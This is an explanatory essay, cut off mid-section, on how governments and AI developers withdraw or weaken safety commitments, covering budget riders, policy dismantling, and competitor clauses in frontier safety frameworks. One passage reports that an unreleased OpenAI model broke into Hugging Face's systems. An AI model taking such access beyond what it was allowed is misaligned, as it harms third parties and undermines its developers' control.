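# How governments and AI developers withdraw public safety commitments, and how to make withdrawal harder

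## What a safety commitment is, and the ways it can end

Governments and the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make public promises about safety. A government may promise to fund an institute that tests new models. A developer may promise not to release a model until it has protections against people who want help with a biological weapon. Either can later withdraw the promise, for example by ending the work but leaving the text in place, or by rewriting the text. In 1995 the United States Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, its own advisory agency on technology, but it never repealed the law behind the office, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). That law is still in the U.S. Code (2024). On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, replaced its safety policy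 with a new version.

### What counts as a commitment

A safety commitment is a public statement by a government or developer that it will take, fund or maintain a stated safety measure. "We take safety seriously" is not a commitment because it names no measure. Plans are harder to classify. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' promises, recommends that companies explain how they would act in various situations but keep these explanations separate from binding commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing the items on the company's safety roadmap as "public goals" that it will openly grade, not "hard commitments". Anthropic has still committed to attempting these goals and grading itself honestly, so it keeps its word if it misses a goal and reports the miss, but not if it stops grading.

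### Who can undo it

Other things being equal, a promise lasts longer when its maker needs other people's agreement to drop it. The table is ordered roughly from the forms that one person can undo to those that need the most agreement.

| Form | Whose agreement it takes to undo it |
|---|---|
| Speech, interview or essay | The speaker's |
| Web page | That of whoever controls the site |
| Executive order | The president's, including a successor's |
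| Company policy | Management's, and the board's if the company's rules require it |
| Company charter (the founding document in law) | The board's and, as a rule, the shareholders' |
| Contract | The other party's; otherwise a court may award damages or order performance |
| Appropriation (a law that provides money) | During its term, the legislature's and the president's; afterwards nobody's, because it runs out |
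| Statute | The legislature's and the president's, or enough votes to override a veto |
| Treaty | The other states', for a change of terms; a state can often leave alone by giving notice |

The weak end of the range includes promises like those in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The essay set out voluntary steps by the company. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, they included delaying pre-training (the first, largest stage of training) of the next frontier model by at least six weeks and moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects. If such a promise appears only in an essay, no published procedure governs its reversal. The restraint on the speaker is the audience cost, which is the support or trust that someone loses by going back on a public promise.

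An executive order can be easier to undo than a company policy. A president can revoke one with a signature. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, must propose any change to it. The board must then approve the change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help choose the board. The company has also promised to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and to log the differences.

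No regulator or court has a vote in that procedure, though. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI, including those for sentencing software and medical devices, as well as the EU's AI Act, and judged developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design. Rost included these commitments because they are what govern the most capable systems in practice. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's.

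Statutes and appropriations look alike in the table because the same people pass both, but an appropriation lapses unless both houses and the president agree to renew it. A statute without an end date stays in force until they agree to repeal it or Congress overrides a veto. Either house or the president can therefore protect such a statute, or let an appropriation lapse, by refusing to agree.

Neither is entrenched, meaning that no rule makes it harder to undo than it was to make. A legislature can write instructions for its successors, but the successors can pass another law.

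A promise that takes more than one form is best judged by its strongest form. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety frameworks, so compliance is a legal duty even though the developers choose much of the content.

### How public money can fail to follow a public promise

American budget practice divides a promise of public money into two laws. An authorisation creates a public body or programme and permits money to be spent on it. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one year. According to Saturno's (2023) guide for members of Congress, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, Congress may give an authorised programme less than the stated sum or nothing at all, even when it has authorised "not less than" a certain amount.

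When Congress gives an agency too little money to carry out its legal duties, those duties remain in force. But unless another law allows it, the agency cannot pay for the unfunded activity with money that Congress gave it for something else. Congress can also expressly deny funds for an activity that the law requires, which stops the agency from carrying it out. An express denial is easier to spot than a shortfall because it is written into a spending law that anyone can cite, whereas a shortfall appears only as a smaller number, and somebody has to notice what the agency no longer does.

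A programme can also lawfully continue after its authorisation has expired if Congress funds it, since the appropriation in effect carries its own authorisation. An authorisation's status, valid or expired, is therefore poor evidence of whether the programme is running. A measure that rests on an executive order alone has a weaker claim to money from the start, because under House rules an order does not count as an authorisation unless it derives from a statute.

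The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October. If Congress has not passed the regular spending laws by then, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps certain programmes and activities running, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Continuing Resolutions* (2025). The stopgap usually funds them at about the previous year's rate. For a programme that Congress has authorised but never funded, that rate is zero, so the programme gets no money under the stopgap unless Congress writes in an exception. This can last until the end of the fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service lists four years since 2000 in which a stopgap ran that long (2007, 2011, 2013 and 2025), and the 2025 stopgap replaced all twelve regular spending bills.

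Spending laws can also carry instructions. An appropriations rider is a clause that forbids or restricts a use of the money. A conditional appropriation releases money only if the recipient takes, or refrains from, a stated action. Saturno points out that spending laws have the same legal force as other laws, and that when two statutes cannot be reconciled, the later one governs. The executive may still delay spending the money or refuse to spend it, which is called impoundment.

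### The promises developers make

Developers put many of their promises about severe risks into a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how a company tests its most capable models for such risks and handles them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) appeared.

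Most of these documents center on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability. OpenAI's framework, for example, describes a "High" level of biological and chemical capability, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches this level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For a higher level, "Critical", the company also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

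A pause commitment is a developer's promise to stop developing or deploying a model if it reaches a capability threshold before the required safeguards are ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight, a count that includes the version Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Some developers add a competitor clause, which lets them lower their safeguards in response to what rivals do.

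If-then promises are hard to monitor. Until a model reaches the stated capability, a developer that intends to keep the promise may behave exactly like one that has privately given it up.

### Withdrawal, revision, breach and expiry

A withdrawal is any act or omission after which a government or developer no longer owes, or no longer provides, everything it promised. Repealing a law is a withdrawal, and so is keeping the law but leaving the agency responsible for it without staff. A quiet reversal is a withdrawal made without an announcement or a stated reason.

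People often use "withdrawal" for three other things.

In a **justified revision**, a government or developer learns that a measure works badly and replaces it with one that serves the original purpose at least as well. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped requiring itself to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who hold its regular clearance, and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead. It cited the sensitivity of some of the material and the company's growth. Whether a change like this is a justified revision depends on whether the reasons are good and the smaller group can do the same job, not on whether a changelog calls it an "update".

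**Non-compliance** means breaking a promise that is still in force, for instance by skipping a promised test. Critics can still demand that the promise be kept, which they can no longer do once the developer has deleted it. Whether a failure counts as non-compliance or withdrawal depends on how long it lasts and what the promise's maker intends. An agency that misses one report has failed to comply, but an agency that has had nobody to write reports for three years and has no plan to hire anyone has withdrawn the measure, even if the statute still requires the reports.

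**Expiry.** Some promises end because their term is up or because their maker has fulfilled them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal that the company removed after meeting it. Anthropic had aimed to find ways around its own chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) combined. Anthropic reports that it met the goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of the target date of 1 January 2027, and it took the goal off the roadmap on 19 October. This was not a withdrawal, but the same archive also includes goals that Anthropic has "meaningfully modified", so a reader has to check the status of each entry before drawing a conclusion.

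### Four strategies of dismantling

Political scientists have long studied how governments cut back their own policies. In *Dismantling Public Policy*, Bauer, Jordan and colleagues (2012) treat dismantling as a distinct kind of policy change, ranging from reduction to complete removal. Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill later sorted the strategies by whether politicians have decided to dismantle and whether they want the public to see it. Gravey and Jordan describe the four resulting types in *Policy dismantling at EU level*.

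In *dismantling by default*, nobody decides to weaken the policy, but its protection shrinks because politicians leave it unchanged as conditions change. AI policies are unusually vulnerable to this because an evaluator may learn nothing about this year's models from tests that challenged last year's. In *arena shifting*, politicians discreetly decide to move the whole policy to another body or level of government, possibly with a different budget. A developer does something similar when it removes a safeguard from its own policy and leaves the matter to an industry association.

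In *symbolic dismantling*, politicians say they will make cuts but do not make them. In *active dismantling*, they make cuts openly and may want credit for them.

Gravey and Jordan examined EU environmental policy from 1992 to 2016, using documents and 17 interviews, and found much talk of dismantling policy but very little actual dismantling. In 1992, for example, Britain listed 37 existing directives and regulations to dismantle. Gravey and Jordan place dismantling on a scale from symbolic to active. A government that commissions a report on red tape is near the symbolic end, and it moves towards the active end if it then builds a coalition for cuts. In AI too, an announced cut to a safety measure is a reason to start watching, but the measure remains in place until somebody acts.

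The scheme fits AI commitments imperfectly. It has no obvious place for a developer that edits a web page without telling anyone, which is a deliberate, hidden change with no shift of arena. Budget starvation means leaving a measure formally in force with too little money, staff or computing power to carry it out. It can result from a decision or from neglect, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Visibility is also a matter of degree. A rider is public law, but it may sit hundreds of pages into a spending bill.

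The evidence behind the scheme also comes from governments. Most recent studies concentrate on environmental and climate policy, according to a 2021 panel description by the International Public Policy Association. The forms the table lists for developers are therefore analogies.

| Mechanism | Strategy | Government form | Developer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Default | A testing body keeps the same mandate and budget while models multiply | Tests and capability thresholds stay the same while models improve |
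| Budget starvation | Default, or active and hidden | An agency keeps its duties without the money or staff for them, sometimes through impoundment | A safety team keeps its remit without the staff or computing power for it |
| Transfer | Arena shifting | Ministers hand a duty to another agency, another level of government or a voluntary scheme | A company moves a safeguard into a looser document or leaves it to an industry body |
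| Quiet reversal by edit | Active and hidden (an addition to the four) | An agency changes guidance or removes a page without notice | A company changes its policy without logging the change |
| Announced cut without effect | Symbolic | A minister promises repeal, commissions a review and stops there | An executive talks of looser safeguards and leaves them alone |
| Added condition | Active | Legislators attach a rider or make an appropriation conditional | A company adds a competitor clause |
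| Postponement | Active | Legislators move the date on which a duty begins | A company moves the date for a promised safeguard or report |
| Redefinition | Active | A regulator narrows the range of models that a duty covers | A company raises the capability threshold that triggers a safeguard |
| Abolition | Active | Legislators repeal a law or expressly deny it money; a president revokes an order | A company publishes a new policy without the measure |

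## How to read a promise before it is tested

To judge whether a safety commitment has shrunk, a reader needs a record of its exact original wording, because small differences matter. The best time to make that record is when the commitment is new and the original text is still online. In July 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, covering models more powerful than any then available in the industry. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The July wording did not cover a trailing company's models until one surpassed all of its competitors' models, while the September wording covered each new model that surpassed the company's own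 previous best.

### What to write down

A useful record of a promise has eight entries. The table shows them for the promise about models with "High" capability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks.

| Entry | What to look for | OpenAI's promise on "High" models |
|---|---|---|
| Operative verb | "Will", "may", "aim to", "expect to" | "Won't deploy" |
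| Trigger | The event that makes the promise fall due, and who determines that it has happened | A model reaches High capability, in the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders |
| Quantity | The amount, and what it is a share of | No number: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Deadline | A date or an event | Before deployment |
| Who decides | The person with the last word | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board may reverse the decision |
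| Who may amend | The person who can change the text | The chief executive or a delegate, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group |
| Notice | Whether the public hears before or after a change, and with what reasons | No notice period |
| Exits | Any condition that ends or loosens the promise | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival builds a comparable model without similar ones |

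How much a promise binds a developer depends on its conditions as well as its verb. OpenAI promises that it "will" work with outside testers on dangerous capabilities, but only if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It could go a year without outside tests and still keep that promise. In a passage that METR quotes, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", wording that does not oblige it to use any of them.

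Vague wording is common in developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most developers used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. The scores involve judgement, and they measure what a developer has written, so a careful company with a vague policy scores badly. But the text is the right thing to measure when recording a promise, because a developer under pressure can rely on its exact wording.

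A trigger that depends on how much help a model gives needs a dated baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021, so the threshold stays where it is as other AI models improve. If a developer compared its model with "existing tools" and gave no date, the threshold would become harder to reach as those tools improved.

Quantities need similar care. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring as "about 20% of compute overhead". This could mean that monitoring adds a fifth to the computing power OpenAI uses, or that it takes up a fifth of some smaller overhead. OpenAI did not promise this figure, but a company that made a promise in the same words could cut monitoring heavily without anyone being able to prove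 it. A share of the computing power a company has today is also very different from the same share of what it has in three years.

A developer cannot be late in keeping a promise that has no deadline. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the level above High. On 1 September 2026 it placed a model called Astra at that level for its hacking abilities, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 version as the policy the company was applying. Even if the update was late, OpenAI broke no promise, because it had only said what it expected.

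For Critical models, OpenAI had made a firmer promise to halt further development until it had "specified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, the promise lets OpenAI resume development once it has written the safeguards down. The separate promise of safeguards during development still applies, but OpenAI judges whether those safeguards are sufficient.

Readers can easily overestimate the power of the people named in a policy. The Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A record that named only this group would make the promise look better protected than it is.

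A company may also make overlapping promises in documents with different rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. This policy has no competitor clause. In it, OpenAI promises to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them, so the public may learn of a change up to a month late. When announcing the new policy, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

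Lowering a safeguard could be allowed under the Preparedness Framework and still breach the Frontier Governance Framework, under which OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Whether it is a breach would depend on what counts as acceptable, which OpenAI judges first. A record of a promise should include the document it comes from and the version.

A clause that weakens a promise can appear far from it in the text. The companies that signed the White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. They did not say how fully a regulation would have to cover those issues, so a company could argue that a narrow law had released it from a broad promise.

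The last step is to archive a dated copy. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, stores each version with its time of capture and a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the text. Changing even one letter of the text changes the hash, so if the archivist publishes the hash at the time of capture, others can later confirm that nobody has altered the copy.

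An archivist should save the policy itself and any other document it relies on for definitions or procedures, not just the page that announces it. For example, one ConductAtlas entry records a change to OpenAI's page about the Frontier Governance Framework between 21 July and 11 August 2026, but the only difference was a new featured article. The framework itself is a separate PDF, which OpenAI could change without changing the page.

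### Clauses that refer to rivals

Competitor clauses deserve closer reading than any other exit, because someone outside the company can trigger them. Anthropic has one, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind each have something similar or related in their frameworks.

OpenAI's clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards for that type of capability, on three conditions:

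- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's announcement described a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but under the framework itself, an unreleased model can also trigger the clause. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has acknowledged a change, but the rest depends largely on OpenAI's own assessment and on how much information it shares.

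Rivals can also affect OpenAI's safeguards in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's poorly protected model could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge a change it makes under the competitor clause, but it has no such duty in this review.

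The threshold that triggers Meta's promise may depend on other developers' models. In the passage METR quotes, Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. But it defines its thresholds by how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If this compares frontier AI with everything else, rivals' models make no difference. It could also compare Meta's model with everything else on the market, including rivals' models. A rival that releases a dangerous model could then keep Meta's model from ever reaching the threshold, and Meta would have no change to announce because its policy would have stayed the same.

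Google DeepMind avoids this ambiguity in its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to METR, version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework counts the harm a model would add to a baseline without generative AI, so rivals' models cannot change the baseline. But in the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That condition could affect the whole framework, and Google DeepMind did not say how many developers would have to fall short, or by how much. Anyone relying on a later version should first check whether it contains the same condition.

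These texts change, so a record of an exit needs a date. METR was still quoting Meta's "uniquely enable" wording in December 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which largely dated from 2023. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. One of its unreleased models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though OpenAI said this was not the only reason for its stricter measures.

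Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI still cited the April 2025 framework in its decision on Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research and monitors them after release, but a description of current practice does not repeal the competitor clause. The clause stands until OpenAI publishes a framework without it, so the latest dated version is the one to check.

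### How everyone's safeguards can fall together

Stelling and colleagues warn that when developers measure risk relative to competitors, standards across the industry could weaken over time. They do not report having observed such a decline. How far standards could fall depends on how the commitments are worded. Suppose developers A and B both have safeguards worth 8 out of 10 and clauses like OpenAI's.

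1. Developer C releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 3.
2. A confirms this, announces a change and drops to 4, which is still more protective than C.
3. B does the same.
4. A newcomer, D, releases a similar model with safeguards worth 1, and A and B drop to 2.

A and B have kept their promises throughout. Each must stay more careful than the rival it points to, so neither can become less careful than the least careful developer. But the standard both must meet now depends on how careful that developer is.

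The condition about overall risk should slow this down, because it lets A lower its safeguards only if the change adds little danger. But once C's model is on the market, it has already raised the risk, so A's contribution looks small by comparison. B can then make the same argument, counting A's weaker safeguards as part of the existing risk. Together, these steps may add a lot of danger even if each one adds little.

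Under the broader reading of "uniquely enable", there is no lower limit on safeguards. Once C has released an unprotected model, B's model no longer "uniquely" enables anything, so B has no duty to apply special safeguards. If C later restores its safeguards, B's unprotected model is still available, and C could remove them again by citing B's model. Neither has a duty to restore its safeguards first.

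The case for competitor clauses is that a fixed threshold penalises the developer who keeps it. If a rival sells an unprotected model that helps with cyberattacks, attackers will use it. The careful developer then loses customers without preventing many attacks, and may also lose money and influence it could have used to make the industry safer. OpenAI makes part of this argument, writing that a rival's conduct can limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk.

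This argument is strongest for misuse, because attackers can switch to another model. It is much weaker for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because a rival's carelessness does not make anyone else's model easier to control. OpenAI's clause is therefore broader than the argument can justify, since it covers AI self-improvement as well as biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, and OpenAI lists the loss of human control among the dangers of self-improvement.

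### Turning vague promises into questions

Some promises are too vague for a reader to fill in the eight entries. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they checked how well companies had kept the White House commitments. The eight commitments ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to using AI against climate change and cancer. Sixteen companies had signed by then, the last being Apple in July 2024.

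The text contained no criteria for judging whether a company had kept a commitment, so Wang and colleagues broke it into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original. For example, they made four questions out of one commitment, under which companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. To earn the point for trust and safety teams, a company had to identify such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

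Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, so even careful readers can differ about what a vague promise requires.

OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, 13.3%, although Apple also had the least time. The average was 53.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy and run a model. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was 17% (the paper also gives 22.9%, but only 17% matches the individual scores it reports). They also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information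 with the government, and no company earned the one for helping citizens understand the technology.

High scores need checking too. Companies averaged 92.2% for watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated content, but half of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. A record should therefore note whether each promise applies to the company that made it.

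Scoring companies on what they disclose has other limits. A company that acted on a commitment could still score zero if Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and publishing too much about security may weaken that security. The method also credits a good step even if the company does something else that works against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show whether signing the commitments changed what a company did.

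Scoring companies on what their web pages say can also mislead someone watching for withdrawals. A company would keep its point if it ended a practice but left the page up, and would lose it if it deleted the page but continued the practice.

### The Seoul promise as a checklist

The companies that agreed at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks also committed "not to develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company sets those thresholds in its own framework, so the promise is less absolute than it sounds. The table splits the promise into items that an outsider can look for and marks those that cannot be checked from public evidence.

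| Item | Public evidence to look for | What outsiders still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The company has set thresholds | A dated framework that states them | Whether they are low enough to prevent intolerable risks |
| It has tested the model against them | A report with the tests, their dates and the results | Whether the tests brought out everything the model can do |
| It has applied safeguards | A description of the safeguards and of attempts to defeat them | Whether they would stop an attacker who tries something new |
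| It has found that the remaining risk is below the thresholds | A named decision-maker and written reasons | Whether commercial pressure affected the finding |
| If the risk is too high, it does not deploy the model | No public release and no access for customers | Whether staff use the model inside the company |
| If the risk is too high, it does not develop the model | A statement that training has stopped | Whether training has in fact stopped |
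| It has concluded that no safeguard will be enough | A date by which it must reach a conclusion | Whether a company that carries on still expects to find one |

Even the first few items are hard to meet. Some signatories have published no framework. METR compared twelve frameworks and found no capability thresholds in three of them (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's). Only seven of the twelve included plans to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing.

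The fourth item also requires a company to say how much risk it accepts. Stelling and colleagues scored every developer below 25% on this, because thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that are not defined in measurable terms. Neither the company nor its critics can then show whether a risk exceeds the threshold.

A framework may also cover only half of the promise. METR found that Amazon and xAI, which both signed at Seoul, had conditions for halting deployment but not for halting development.

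A more modest promise can be easier to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public". An outsider can ask for an assessment and compare its date with the release date. But a promise to assess a model does not by itself prevent a company from releasing a dangerous one.

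The Seoul promise aims to keep dangerous models off the market, but it applies only if a company cannot keep the risk down. A company that is still looking for better safeguards has not concluded that none will work, so unless it has set a date for ending the search, it can keep training indefinitely without breaking the promise as written.

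## How legislatures withdraw a measure through conditions on money

A legislature can end a safety measure without repealing the law behind it. It can refuse to fund the measure, forbid spending money on it, or give money only to recipients who drop it. In the United States, these decisions appear in a yearly series of documents, only some of which are legally binding.

### From the budget request to the final law

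The president's budget request comes first and is only a proposal. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic research, by 57%. Congressional negotiators settled on $8.8 billion, about 3% less than in fiscal 2025, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The administration also wanted to end the foundation's education programmes, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the agreed bill lists $938 million for them. A requested cut to a safety body is therefore a warning and does not itself take away the body's money.

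The House and Senate appropriations committees then write their own bills. These bills are not binding until they become law, and the amounts can change at every step. For fiscal 2026, the White House proposed $57 million for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that oversees federal broadband grants. A House subcommittee recommended $47 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Delays Markup of FY26 NTIA Bill*. The final law provided $51 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Law Allocating $51M for NTIA, Requires BEAD Funds Briefing*.

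Committees also publish a report or explanatory statement with each bill, and negotiators from the two houses usually issue a joint one with the final version. Lawmakers use these documents to give agencies more detailed instructions. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) lists several about AI, including one for the Federal Communications Commission to brief lawmakers within 60 days on illegal AI-generated robocalls.

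Instructions in committee reports have no legal force. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court considered the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled children that committee reports had mentioned for years. Congress had never set money aside for the programme in a statute, so the agency could spend its lump sum on something else. Agencies usually follow the reports anyway, because the same committees write their next budget. But a safety measure that appears only in a report can end without any change in the law.

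A bill can make part of a committee report binding by referring to it. For example, the House's fiscal 2027 bill for Commerce, Justice and science agencies reserves $274,567,600 of the research money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for projects listed in a table in the committee's report. If Congress enacts that clause, NIST, which houses the government's AI testing centre, will have to spend that money as the table specifies.

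A rider is part of the bill, so it becomes law with the rest. One rider in the same House bill would bar officials from spending money to carry out a 2022 White House memorandum on free public access to federally funded research. The memorandum would remain in place, but nobody could be paid to apply it. To block a federal AI testing standard in the same way, lawmakers would only have to replace the memorandum's title in the rider with the standard's.

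A conditional appropriation lets the recipient get the money by meeting a condition. The House bill would give the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) $1.3 billion, but the bureau could not commit $780 million of that (60%) unless it processed certain firearms applications within 120 days if filed on paper and 60 days if filed electronically.

A rider's wording determines which money it covers and how long it lasts. A ban on using funds "made available by this Act" covers only the money in that law, most of which is available for one year. "This or any other Act" extends the ban to money from other laws, but does not by itself extend it to later years. Adding "hereafter" usually makes the ban permanent. A one-year rider can also last for decades if Congress keeps copying it into the next bill.

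A stopgap funding law normally carries forward the previous year's conditions along with the money, and it can also contain riders of its own. The stopgap of September 2026 temporarily barred the administration from implementing a regulation on federal grants, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). Tom Cole, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, nevertheless praised the law for having "no poison pills".

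### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, had a budget of about $22 million by fiscal 1995. Republicans, who had just won both houses, looked for savings in Congress's own spending. In the spending law for fiscal 1996, Congress gave the office about $3.6 million, and only to pay for its "orderly closure".

The office closed on 29 September 1995, seven weeks before the president signed that law. Both houses had already agreed to end its funding, and it had no money for the new fiscal year. An agency can therefore close before the decision to end its funding becomes law, because staff leave and managers plan for the expected budget.

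The 1972 law is still in force and provides for a board, a director and duties, so the office's supporters need only an appropriation to reopen it. House appropriators proposed $6 million for this in their fiscal 2020 bill, but the final law did not include the money. The office has now been closed for three decades.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, replaced part of what Congress had withdrawn. It began making technology assessments in 2002, after a gap of several years, and set up a larger team for them in 2019, but it worked without the board of members from both parties that had overseen the original office.

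### The Dickey Amendment

In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, paid for research on gun injuries. The National Rifle Association and its allies in Congress accused the agency of using this research to campaign for gun control, and some of them tried to abolish its injury centre.

They got something narrower in the spending law for fiscal 1997, signed on 30 September 1996. Congress provided that none of the centre's injury-prevention money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". The clause is named after Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas. Congress also redirected $2.6 million of the centre's budget, the amount the CDC had spent on gun-injury research the year before, to research on brain injuries.

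Most federal research on gun injuries stopped for more than two decades, even though the rider did not mention research and a study of how often children find loaded guns at home does not advocate anything. The rider and the cut arrived together in 1996, so we cannot tell from that year's events which one was responsible, but later events help to separate their effects.

| Date | The rider | Money set aside for gun research | What the CDC did |
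|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Congress adds it | Congress redirects $2.6 million | Ends most of its gun-injury research |
| 2013 | Unchanged, but President Obama tells the CDC that research is not advocacy | None: Congress refuses the $10 million he requests | Resumes little |
| 2018 | Unchanged, but an explanatory statement confirms that the CDC may study the causes of gun violence | None | Starts no major programme |
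| Fiscal 2020 | Unchanged | $25 million, split equally between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health | Funds new studies |

Clarifying the text twice without providing money changed little. Funding restarted the research, even though the text stayed the same. This suggests that the lack of money was the main obstacle in the later years.

The text still mattered, though, because it was vague. After 1996 the CDC had a general injury budget and could lawfully have spent some of it on gun studies. Officials mostly chose not to. They could not tell where Congress would draw the line between reporting that guns in the home are dangerous and promoting gun control, and they had just seen that a dispute could lose them funding.

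The rider deterred some agencies more than others. Congress extended it to the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, in fiscal 2012, but the institutes still paid for some gun studies after Obama's instruction. The fiscal 2020 result does not show the effect of money alone, because Democrats had won the House by then, so officials also had less reason to fear another cut. Dickey had changed his mind by 2012, when he and Mark Rosenberg, the former head of the CDC's injury centre, publicly called for gun research.

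The same combination could work against an AI testing body. Congress could stop its dangerous-capability tests without banning any of them, by forbidding the body to "promote regulation" and cutting its funding by the amount budgeted for those tests. Anyone assessing such a rider should check whether it comes with a cut matching the budget for particular work, then see whether the agency stops work that the text allows.

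### Broadband money and state AI laws

In the third case, federal politicians have tried to use money to make states give up their own safety measures. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend fast internet access.

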